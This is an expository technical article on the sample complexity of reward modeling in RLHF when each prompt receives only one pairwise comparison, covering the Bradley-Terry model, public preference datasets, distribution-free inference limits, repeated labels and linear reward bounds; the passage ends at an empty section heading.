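# Sample complexity of preference learning when each prompt is compared only once

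## Preference data in which almost no prompt repeats

Preference learning fits a statistical model to judgments of which of two things is better. Developers of large language models use it where no program can check an answer, for instance to make explanations clearer or refusals less frequent. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments of its responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they optimize the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Many developers now add a stage in which software checks answers to mathematics and coding problems. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical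 survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that such checks cover a narrow notion of quality. Developers therefore still rely on preferences for helpfulness, tone and much of safety.

In the data for the second step, nearly every prompt (the text given to the language model) occurs once, with two responses and one judgment comparing them. A reward model's score on a new prompt therefore depends entirely on judgments about other prompts. The sample complexity is the smallest number of comparisons n for which the fitted model's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It depends on what counts as an error (a wrong score, a wrong prediction of which response people prefer, or a bad final policy) and on what one assumes about how prompts resemble each other.

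### From a judgment to a reward

A comparison usually begins with a person writing a prompt. For HH-RLHF, a dataset of "helpful and harmless" dialogue that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, crowdworkers wrote their own messages and chose between two replies. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published practices, infers that no prior pool of prompts existed. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website for comparing chatbots, a visitor also writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and then votes for one, declares a tie or rejects both (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Some projects ask how strongly the annotator prefers one response, but most of them then reduce the answer to a binary label. Others replace the annotator with a large language model, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which selects one pair of responses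 for each prompt.

Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 participants. A participant asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. It was more accurate, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label does not show which of these differences led to the choice.

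To turn such labels into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, it sets the chance that a judge prefers y at

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

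Here r is the reward function and σ is the sigmoid, which converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A reward difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Training searches for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Write y⁺ for the preferred response in a comparison and y⁻ for the other. The loss over n comparisons is the average negative log-likelihood:

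L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. It then assigns probability 0.73 to the participant's choice, and this comparison adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the sum. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the comparison would add 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average. Lambert reports that developers usually pass through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

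The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so adding the same constant to both does not change the result. Because both responses answer the same prompt, this constant can differ between prompts. Without further assumptions, the data therefore cannot establish that a good poem deserves a higher score than a good proof. This does little harm, because choosing a good policy (the rule, usually a language model, that produces a response to each prompt) requires only the ranking of responses to the same prompt.

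The formula also rests on assumptions about annotators, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a sufficient set. Every response has a fixed true reward. Each annotator perceives that reward with a personal bias and picks the response that seems better. The difference between the biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, independently across comparisons. A Gaussian distribution would give the older Thurstone model instead. Using the same distribution for every comparison is a strong assumption, because it makes judgments between two jokes as noisy as judgments between two sums. In both cases, a reward difference of 1 means that annotators pick the higher-reward response 73% of the time.

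### What connects one prompt to another

The embedding links different prompts, and the loss does not. The embedding is a vector of d numbers that a language model computes from a prompt together with a response. A typical reward model takes this vector from the network's last layer, at the final token of the text, and applies a linear function to get a single score. Liu, Shi and Sun list the lengths of these vectors for several models: 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

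If φ(x, y) is the embedding and the reward is a weighted sum of its entries, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), then fitting the Bradley-Terry model amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings. The weights η are the same for every prompt, so each comparison affects the scores of responses to every other prompt. Sun and colleagues liken this to sports analysts predicting a new team's strength from its line-up or funding before it has played a match. In both cases, the prediction is only as good as the features. Sun and colleagues' theory assumes that the embedding is known and fixed, but in practice developers tend to train the whole network, which changes the embedding.

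The third step puts the reward model to use. The policy generates responses to a supply of prompts, the reward model r̂ scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization adjusts the policy toward higher scores. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this step. The objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

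E[r̂(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the first term is the average learned reward of the policy's responses, the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far π has moved from the reference policy π_ref, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it uses the same records and the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

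In this third step, the policy generates new responses that no annotator has judged. As optimization continues, the responses become less like those in the preference data. Past some point, the learned reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimization.

### The shape of the datasets

Most public datasets compare each prompt only once, with some deliberate exceptions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for HH-RLHF, PRISM and the paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, built with annotators from five countries. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* page describes a release of Arena votes, and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides votes on pairs of AI-built websites. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from Nvidia. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref,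 which has both expert and crowdworker labels.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Responses per prompt | Judgments per pair | One-comparison pattern? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM | 27,172 | Several on the first turn | 1 | Partly | Zhang and colleagues |
| Arena 140K | 128,287 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Stanford AIMS Lab |
| Arena Webdev Preferences | 6,858 | 2 websites | 1 | Yes | *Interaction-as-a-Judge* |
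| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 2 | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | One pair, several annotators | Wang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | 10,461 on 5,323 prompts | About 2 pairs | 4 | No | *ResponseRank* |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 4 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts | No | Zhang and colleagues |

The exceptions differ in how much repetition reaches the reward model. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues average the three annotations that agree best and round the result, so each pair still enters training with one label, though a less noisy one. *ResponseRank* trains on one of MultiPref's four annotations for each pair, drawn at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". Community Alignment preserves disagreement between people. Zhang and colleagues call it the first preference dataset in which annotators overlap on prompts. That seems too strong, since MultiPref and Nvidia's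 earlier HelpSteer2-Preference also have several annotators per pair, but Community Alignment does have far more annotators on each of its shared prompts.

Other projects collect more responses per prompt instead of adding annotators. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had labelers rank between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Those pairs are highly correlated, and according to Lambert, the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled them into the data as if they were independent. The developers instead kept all pairs from one prompt in the same training batch and averaged their losses. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a smaller expert dataset of this kind, with 5,386 pairs on 2,243 prompts. Each prompt typically has one accepted response, mostly written by an expert, and two or three rejected ones.

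The larger dataset in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same format, with each record containing a conversation, a chosen response and a rejected one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained reward models on a curated 26 million, using only the Bradley-Terry loss. During curation, when the current reward model misjudged a pair that humans had checked, they used embeddings to find similar pairs and had language models label those.

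Prompts rarely repeat, mainly because people write them freely, but also because the prompt in a conversation includes everything before the response being judged. Two people who open with the same question therefore soon have different prompts. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average context is 3.5 turns and about 2,600 characters long. Arena also lets visitors continue after a vote. LMArena (2025), the organization then running the site, reported that about 70% of votes were the first in their session, which leaves roughly 30% on prompts that contain part of an earlier exchange. Exact repetition is also a strict test because it treats differently worded requests for the same thing as different prompts. Thousands of people may ask for help with a cover letter, each in different words, and a good embedding would place their prompts close together.

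A single label is also a noisy record of what the annotator thinks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every pair had the same preference probability p and the two judgments were independent, agreement would be p² + (1 − p)², and 68% would correspond to p = 0.8, or a reward difference of about 1.4. This is only a rough estimate because the sample is small and real pairs vary. Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement between annotators in HelpSteer3-Preference (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but they measured it after removing outlying annotations and the pairs with large disagreements.

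### Ranking chatbots is a different problem

Arena's leaderboard also uses the Bradley-Terry model, and its success there can make reward modeling look better supported than it is. When the Arena 140K votes are used to rank chatbots, the items being compared are 53 models, each of which appears in about 4,800 comparisons on average. When the same votes are used to train a reward model, the items are individual responses to prompts, and nearly every response appears in only one comparison.

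Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with an earlier snapshot of Arena, which had 130 models, 1.7 million comparisons and more than 26,000 matches per model. By November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard had grown to 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, or about 43,000 votes per model (Arena, 2026). Estimating separate scores for N players from random pairings takes on the order of N log N comparisons. For 130 chatbots that is about 630, leaving constants aside, and Arena had thousands of times as many. In reward modeling, the players are prompt-response pairs, and N of them give only N/2 comparisons. If all the responses in HH-RLHF are distinct, it has about 339,000 players, for which N log N is 4.3 million, but only 169,352 comparisons. More data of the same kind would not close the gap, because every new comparison adds two new players. Separate scores would fail even with enough comparisons,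 because no chain of comparisons connects one prompt to another.

Dense data also allow researchers to test the Bradley-Terry model itself. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) uses 1.8 million Arena votes to check whether Bradley-Terry scores predict how often one chatbot beats another. The predictions are not quite right, since votes between versions of the same chatbot are 1.37 times as decisive as the scores imply. The test works because many people voted on the same pairs of chatbots. With only one vote on a pair of responses, researchers have no observed frequency to compare with the predicted 73%. They can still pool comparisons across prompts and check whether predictions near 73% come true about 73% of the time, but errors in opposite directions on different kinds of prompt can cancel in the average.

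A leaderboard also only has to score chatbots that people have already voted on, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, often to prompts that don't appear in the preference data. How can it score responses to a new prompt, and how would anyone find out that a score was wrong?

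## What one comparison reveals about its own prompt

The simplest way to learn from comparisons is to give every response its own score and fit all the scores by maximum likelihood, as Arena does with chatbots. On single-comparison data this method fails for every prompt, because the data determine which response gets the higher score but not by how much.

### Separate scores diverge

For a prompt with two responses, let d be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. The comparison adds −log σ(d) to the loss, which is 0.69 at d = 0, 0.31 at d = 1 and 0.05 at d = 3. Because this term keeps falling as d grows, no finite d minimizes it, and the best fit is an infinite difference in favor of the response the annotator picked.

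Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, analyze three options with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first option with the second a thousand times and with the third only once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the reward difference between the first two options. In the single comparison, the first option wins with probability 0.73, and its fitted advantage over the third then goes to +∞. The third option wins with probability 0.27, and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward then always picks it, even though its true reward is 0. Zhu and colleagues attribute this failure to a long tail of rarely compared pairs, and when each prompt is compared only once, every pair is in that tail. If ten prompts each have a true reward difference of 1, scores fitted separately for each prompt rank all ten pairs correctly with probability 0.73¹⁰, or about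 4%.

A few more labels on the same pair may still not yield a useful estimate. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 theorem that scores are finite if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. With two responses, each must win at least once. Two labels meet this condition only if they conflict, and the estimated difference is then exactly 0. If 70% of annotators prefer one response, five labels are still unanimous 17% of the time, in which case the estimate diverges.

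A penalty on large score differences keeps the fitted difference finite. If the developer adds (λ/2)d² to the loss for each pair, the fitted difference d solves σ(−d) = λd. This equation contains nothing specific to the pair, so every pair in the dataset gets the same difference, and the label determines only which response scores higher. The developer sets the size of the difference by choosing λ. It is 1 when λ = 0.27 and 3 when λ = 0.016.

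The label does give some information about which response is better. If both responses are equally likely to be the better one beforehand, and the true difference between them is 1, the label raises the probability that the chosen response is better from 50% to 73%. This is 0.16 bits of information, out of the one bit needed to be certain.

### Half as many comparisons as responses

In classical theory, each item is compared with several others, which avoids the problem. If each response is a point in a graph and each comparison is a line between two points, scores in disconnected parts of the graph have no common scale. Connecting N points takes at least N − 1 lines, but in single-comparison data every line is disconnected from the rest.

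Random pairing takes more than N − 1 comparisons, because many of them involve responses that have already been compared. If each response takes part in c comparisons on average, a fraction of about e^(−c) takart in none. The expected number of responses with no comparisons, N·e^(−c), drops below one only when c exceeds log N, which is where the N log N threshold comes from. Sun and colleagues give this threshold as a lower bound and put the best known method at N log³ N. Fang and colleagues report proofs that close the gap by showing that on the order of N log N random comparisons is enough to make every score accurate at once. In preference data, nearly all of those comparisons would have to be between responses to different prompts.

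Annotators could in principle judge whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another, an approach that Sun and colleagues study. These judgments would connect the prompts directly. Ordinary preference datasets don't contain them, and developers instead connect prompts by making the score a function of the embedding.

### Overfitting when comparisons are reused

A large neural reward model has enough parameters to score each response almost independently. Each extra pass through the data (an epoch) pushes the fitted score differences further toward the labels, including those that favor the worse response by chance.

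Zhu and colleagues reproduced this on HH-RLHF. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth to generate new labels, then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those labels. With the usual loss, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs. A policy trained against the best version of the reward model began to overoptimize within a few thousand steps.

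Their remedy softens the labels by replacing each one, after every epoch, with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. In the experiments, the test loss then kept falling and the policy's true reward kept rising. Their explanation is that scores for frequently compared pairs reach the right values before the labels have moved much, whereas labels for rare pairs drift to one half. This does not explain the result on HH-RLHF, where every pair has one comparison and the analysis gives no reason to trust one label over another. The benefit there presumably comes from similarities between prompts, which the analysis leaves out.

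A simpler calculation in the same paper helps explain why developers stop after one epoch. If all scores start equal, one gradient step makes the difference between two options' scores proportional to their net wins. When each pair is compared only once, every pair gets the same modest difference, much as it would with a penalty.

Later practice has mostly kept to this rule. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data" and attributes it to memorization. Cohere trained its reward model for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on about 350,000 better ones. It used soft labels throughout, with a target of 0.999 instead of 1 for a trusted comparison and 0.5 for a trusted tie. With a target of 0.999, the loss is smallest when the two scores differ by 6.9, so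 training doesn't push the difference toward infinity.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) instead found in their own training runs that more than one epoch can help, contrary to accepted practice. The two findings may be compatible because they use different measures. *RewardBench 2* mostly tests accuracy, or whether a reward model scores one correct response above three incorrect ones. Zhu and colleagues tracked the cross-entropy loss, which also penalizes overconfidence. Suppose annotators prefer the better response 73% of the time and a reward model predicts 99.9%. The model ranks the responses correctly, but its average loss on fresh labels is 1.87, much worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50%. A second epoch could therefore improve a model's rankings while making its probabilities much less accurate.

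### What cancels within a pair

Only reward differences matter, so any part of the reward that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. The developer therefore never has to estimate this large group of unknowns.

Epidemiologists use the same cancellation in matched studies. They pair each patient with a healthy person of similar age and background, and every pair has its own baseline risk. Conditional logistic regression takes as given that exactly one person in each pair is ill and models which one it is. That probability depends only on how the two people differ, for instance in their exposure to a chemical, so the baseline cancels. Fitting a separate baseline for each pair would wrongly double the estimated effect of the exposure, even in a very large study. Preference data is already conditioned in this way, because the labeler must choose exactly one of the two responses.

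Direct preference optimization also depends on prompt-only terms canceling in a comparison. Liu, Shi and Sun show that the reward implied by a policy contains a term τ log Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model, but the term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when they are compared, which makes the method practical.

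A prompt-specific noise level does not vanish. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models in which a factor β multiplies the reward difference, so that the preference probability is σ(β(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))). A large β means an annotator's choices follow the reward closely. Some versions let β vary with the kind of prompt, since a person may judge recipes reliably and legal advice almost at random. If a recipe prompt has β = 1 and a reward difference of 0.85, and a legal question has β = 0.25 and a difference of 3.4, annotators prefer the better response 70% of the time in both cases. Even unlimited labels on the two pairs would reveal only the product of β and the difference, which is the same for both.

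A positive β(x) preserves the ranking of the two responses but not the size of the learned reward. The size affects the policy because, under the KL-penalized objective, the best policy weights each response by exp(r/τ). Multiplying the reward by β(x) therefore has the same effect as changing the penalty from τ to τ/β(x), which keeps the policy closer to the reference policy on prompts with noisy labels. This caution may be sensible, or it may only reflect who happened to label certain prompts, such as the legal questions.

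### Three explanations for the same labels

Suppose every pair in a dataset contains a long response and a short one, the embedding records nothing else that matters, and annotators choose the long response in 70% of comparisons. At least three situations would produce this figure:

| Source of the 70% | Long response chosen, one label per prompt | Two annotators agree on a pair | One annotator, asked twice, agrees |
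|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: every judgment is an independent draw with a 70% chance of "long" | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Disagreement: 70% of annotators always prefer long, 30% always prefer short | 70% | 58% | 100% |
| Missing knowledge: everyone prefers long on 70% of prompts and short on the other 30% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The 58% is the chance that two independent draws match, 0.7² + 0.3². With one label per prompt, the dataset looks the same in all three cases, however large it is. Training therefore produces the same reward model, which scores the long response 0.85 higher. The model is also perfectly calibrated in all three cases, since its 70% predictions come true 70% of the time.

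A policy trained on this reward will favor long responses. Under pure noise, that is the right choice on every prompt. Under disagreement, it suits most people and consistently displeases the rest. If knowledge is missing, then on 30% of prompts the policy gives a response that everyone dislikes. A better embedding could fix this last problem, raising prediction accuracy from 70% to 100%, but it would not help with pure noise.

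A few repeated labels would be enough to separate noise from missing knowledge. A single pair on which two annotators disagree rules out the third row of the table. If noise is the explanation, six pairs with two labels each will include at least one disagreement 96% of the time. Separating noise from disagreement between people requires asking the same person to label the same pair again.

Even with single labels, a developer might find a feature that predicts when the short response wins, such as a request for a one-word answer, which would show that knowledge was missing. Failing to find one proves little, because an untested feature might predict it.

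### What no method can guarantee

Statisticians have generalized this example into a theorem. Let X be a prompt together with its two responses, and let π(X) be the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. A developer wants a method that uses n labeled inputs to compute an interval for π(X) at a new input X. The method is distribution-free if, however the labels depend on the inputs, the interval contains the true probability at least, say, 90% of the time, averaged over new inputs.

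Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that distribution-free 90% confidence intervals for the true probability are nearly useless when inputs never repeat. Any such interval must also contain the new label, which is 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. If the true probability is 0.7 everywhere, the interval's average length must be at least 1 − 0.1/(2 × 0.3) = 0.83, where the maximum is 1. This bound does not depend on the sample size, so more comparisons cannot bring the average length below 0.83.

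The proof replaces one row of the table with another. In the first, labels are pure noise, with π = 0.7 for every input. In the second, each input has a fixed probability of 1 or 0, with a 70% chance of 1. Since no input repeats, the dataset has the same distribution in both cases. A method that is valid under every relation between inputs and labels must be valid in the second case, so its intervals must reach 0 or 1 most of the time in both.

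A reward model may still estimate the probabilities very well, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that it has, unless the developer assumes something about how π varies between inputs. Standard methods give intervals that shrink as data accumulate if π changes smoothly and the developer knows how smoothly, or if the reward is linear in a known embedding. Every useful sample-complexity bound for single-comparison data therefore depends on an assumption about how prompts resemble each other, which the data can contradict but not fully confirm.

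Text is discrete, however, so inputs could repeat. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out how much repetition is enough for the intervals to shrink. Let M be the effective support size, which is roughly the number of distinct inputs that account for most of the probability. If M is much larger than n², a sample will almost certainly contain no repeats, and the intervals cannot shrink. If M is much smaller than n², they can shrink, and their shortest possible length is on the order of M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

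The square comes from the birthday problem, since n inputs form about n²/2 pairs, each of which might match. This makes the requirement surprisingly mild. With as many comparisons as HH-RLHF and a million equally likely inputs, most inputs would never appear in the data, yet the formula gives a length of about 0.08, ignoring constants. At that sample size, n² is about 29 billion. Real preference data probably still fail the requirement, because an input includes both responses. Thousands of people may type the same greeting, but sampled replies longer than a few words will rarely match word for word. Lee and Barber also show that knowing the distribution of inputs does not improve the bound, so a large collection of unlabeled prompts would not help.

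These results concern the probability for an individual input, but averages over many inputs are much easier to estimate. Ten thousand held-out comparisons with one label each are enough to estimate, to within about one percentage point, how often a reward model agrees with annotators.

### What a second label adds

Suppose a reward model predicts the probability p̂ = 0.7, and each label is 1 if the annotator chose the long response and 0 otherwise. With one label y, the natural error measure is (y − p̂)². It averages 0.21 both under pure noise and when knowledge is missing, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. With two independent labels on the same pair, one can use the product (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂), which averages 0 under pure noise and 0.21 when knowledge is missing. In general, its average equals the mean squared distance between p̂ and the true probability. Lee and Barber's interval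 uses this product for inputs that occur exactly twice.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this idea in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They train a model to predict two labels for the same input and let it see the first before predicting the second, which they liken to a student peeking at someone else's answer. If the model's uncertainty comes entirely from noise in the labels, the first label doesn't help, and the prediction for the second stays at 70%. If it comes entirely from missing knowledge, the first label reveals the answer, and the prediction jumps to 0% or 100%. The size of the jump measures how much the model did not know. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model with calibrated predictions for pairs of labels also gives correct estimates, on average, of how far its single-label probabilities are from the truth.

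They also show that Barber's impossibility result no longer applies once a held-out set has two labels per input. The resulting intervals need no assumption about how inputs relate to labels, but they are wide. Even if the estimated mean squared error is only 0.001, a 95% interval extends at least 0.14 to either side of the prediction.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small images with more than 50 human labels each. They compared it with an ensemble of eight networks, whose disagreement is used to estimate uncertainty. All the models trained on two labels per image, but only the new method treated them as a pair. On the original task, the ensemble estimated its squared error at 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. On a harder version with scrambled pixels and extra classes, the actual error rose to 0.148 while the ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014. The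 best model trained on pairs estimated its error at 0.153, close to the actual 0.150. Researchers often use ensembles to judge the uncertainty of reward models too, and those estimates may also be too low, although images are a much simpler case than prompts with long responses.

Even two labels per pair can't show whether disagreement is spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in some of them. The ten participants who judged the same pairs twice agreed with themselves 68% of the time. That would happen if they chose the better response with probability 0.8 on every pair. It would also happen if 36% of pairs always got the same answer and the other 64% were coin flips. A third label would not separate these two cases, because all three labels would match 52% of the time in both. A fourth would separate them slightly, with all four matching 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the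 second.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) develops the general theory for k labels per input. These labels make it possible to estimate the first k moments (mean, variance and so on) of the distribution of true probabilities among inputs that the model treats alike. The error in the estimate of the full distribution shrinks only as 1/√k, and the number of examples the procedure needs grows as 2^k for binary labels. But two labels are enough to separate noise from missing knowledge if one measures uncertainty by variance, and for many purposes this separation is what matters. Ahdritz and colleagues stress that no method can remove the need for repeated labels.

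All of this assumes that the labels on a pair are independent draws from the same population. Two annotators who discuss their answers, or one who remembers an earlier choice, will agree too often, and noise will be mistaken for missing knowledge. Repeated labels also don't show whether the annotators are right, because they will agree perfectly if they all fall for the same confidently stated mistake. Datasets with several labels per pair often discard the information about agreement anyway. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, averages three judgments into one.

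### More responses instead of more labels

A developer can also learn more about a prompt by collecting more responses to it. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) analyzes a small example that shows how much this helps and when it stops helping. In the example, one prompt has K responses, and annotators label every pair n times. A general preference model estimates a separate probability for each pair, so it can represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A scalar reward model can't represent cycles because it gives each response a single number.

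Formenti and colleagues assume that scalar rewards are correct and, to keep the algebra simple, that the preference probability is ½ plus the reward difference, without the sigmoid. The scalar model can then estimate a response's reward from all K − 1 pairs that include it, whereas the general model has only the n labels on each pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any preference probability is at most

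√( log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n) ) for the general preference model, and

√( 2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / (nK²) ) for the scalar reward model.

The second bound is smaller by a factor on the order of √K. With nine responses, ten labels per pair and δ = 0.05, the bounds are 0.60 and 0.34. Formenti and colleagues use this difference to argue that general preference models may leave larger errors for a policy to exploit.

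With two responses, the advantage disappears because the scalar model's estimate of the preference probability reduces to the observed share of wins, which is also the general model's estimate. With ten labels, the bound is 0.43 for the general model and 0.47 for the scalar model. The scalar model's bound is higher only because its proof has a looser step. With a single label, both bounds exceed 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities, so they are uninformative.

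The same reasoning applies to the Bradley-Terry model. Any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one reward difference, and a preference cycle needs at least three responses. For a prompt with only two responses, the model therefore rules out no probability in that range and doesn't make the probability easier to estimate. The model restricts the preferences only when the reward differences on separate prompts must come from one shared function of the embedding.

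## How linear reward models combine comparisons on different prompts

The simplest function that all prompts can share is the weighted sum introduced earlier, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). The embedding φ(x, y) has d entries, and we now write the weights as θ instead of η. If the embedding stays fixed during training, statisticians can work out in some detail how much can be learned from the data.

For comparison i, let zᵢ be the embedding of the first response minus the embedding of the second. Fitting θ is then logistic regression, where σ(θ·zᵢ) is the probability that the first response is preferred. The prompt affects the fit only through zᵢ, so two comparisons with the same difference are treated the same, even if one is about tax law and the other about a birthday poem.

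### An example with four prompts

Suppose the embedding has only two entries, the accuracy of a response and its length. Annotators compare one pair of responses for each of four prompts. The last column shows the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

| Prompt | Chosen response compared with the other | Difference (accuracy, length) |
|---|---|---|
| History question | More accurate by 1, equally long | (1, 0) |
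| Recipe | Equally accurate, longer by 1 | (0, 1) |
| Tax question | More accurate by 1, shorter by 1 | (1, −1) |
| Travel plan | Less accurate by 1, equally long | (−1, 0) |

Any positive weights rank the first three pairs correctly if the weight on accuracy is larger than the weight on length. Doubling such weights lowers the loss, so the fitted weights grow without bound, just as separate scores do. The fourth choice conflicts with the first, which makes the best weights finite, at 0.84 for accuracy and 0.42 for length.

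No single comparison determines either weight. The history and travel comparisons alone would cancel out and give accuracy a weight of zero. The tax comparison raises that weight because the annotator chose the more accurate response even though it was shorter, and the recipe comparison suggests that length should have a positive weight too.

Now take a fifth prompt that no annotator has seen, a request for an email. One response has accuracy 3 and length 1, and the other has accuracy 1 and length 2. Their scores are 2.94 and 1.68, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer the first with probability σ(1.26), or 78%.

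Four comparisons are far too few to trust this prediction. By the usual formula for logistic regression, the difference of 1.26 has a standard error of 2.5. If the dataset had 400 different prompts, 100 for each row of the table, the weights would be the same, but the standard error would fall to 0.25, and a 95% confidence interval for the preference probability would run from 68% to 85%. The estimate would become more precise even though no prompt repeats, because the same kinds of difference between responses recur across prompts.

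### The matrix of differences

The precision of the fit depends on which differences the data contain, and a d × d matrix records this:

Σ = (1/n)(z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ).

In the example, the rows of Σ are (0.75, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.5). Σ does not depend on the labels, because swapping the two responses changes the sign of zᵢ but leaves zᵢzᵢᵀ unchanged. A developer can therefore compute Σ before paying for any judgments.

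The matrix can also be used to measure error. For any vector v, the Σ-norm is ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv), which equals the root mean square of v·zᵢ over the n comparisons. If v is the fitted weights minus the true weights, then v·zᵢ is the error in the reward difference for comparison i. A Σ-norm error of 0.3 means that the fitted reward differences are typically off by 0.3 on the pairs in the data.

### A bound that needs no repeated prompts

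Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound this error. Their Lemma 3.1 applies to the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂. When Σ is invertible, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ), where γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

θ* is the vector of true weights, L is the maximum length of any embedding, and B is the maximum length that the developer allows for the weight vector. C is a constant that does not depend on the problem, but the lemma does not give its value. A more general version also covers a matrix Σ that has no inverse, by adding a small number λ to each diagonal entry of Σ and a term λB² under the square root.

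The number γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the reward differences that the model allows. The slope is 0.25 at a reward difference of 0 and 0.045 at 3. Where the slope is small, labels provide little information about the size of the difference. Annotators prefer the better response 99.75% of the time if the difference is 6 and 99.91% if it is 7, so telling these differences apart takes thousands of labels.

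The proof has three steps:

1. The curvature of the loss is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ, with each term multiplied by the sigmoid's slope for that comparison. No slope is below γ, so the loss curves at least as strongly as γΣ. Moving away from the minimum by a Σ-distance of t therefore raises the loss by at least an amount proportional to γt².
2. At the true weights, the gradient of the loss is an average of n terms, each of which is zᵢ times the gap between the preference probability and the label. These gaps average zero and are independent, so they largely cancel. After rescaling by Σ, each of the d directions contributes at most about 1/n to the squared length of the gradient. Its length is therefore about √(d/n), and log(1/δ) allows for bad luck.
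3. The fitted weights have a loss no higher than the true weights. The noise in the gradient can therefore push θ̂ only as far as the curvature permits, which is about √(d/n) divided by γ.

The lemma holds for any fixed list of differences, whether they come from one prompt or from n different ones, so the argument does not require any prompt to occur twice. Zhu and colleagues add that the two responses in a comparison can even answer different prompts. The proof does require independent labels and a true reward that is exactly linear in a known embedding. Linearity makes repeated prompts unnecessary, and Barber's theorem implies that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

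### What the bound gives for realistic data

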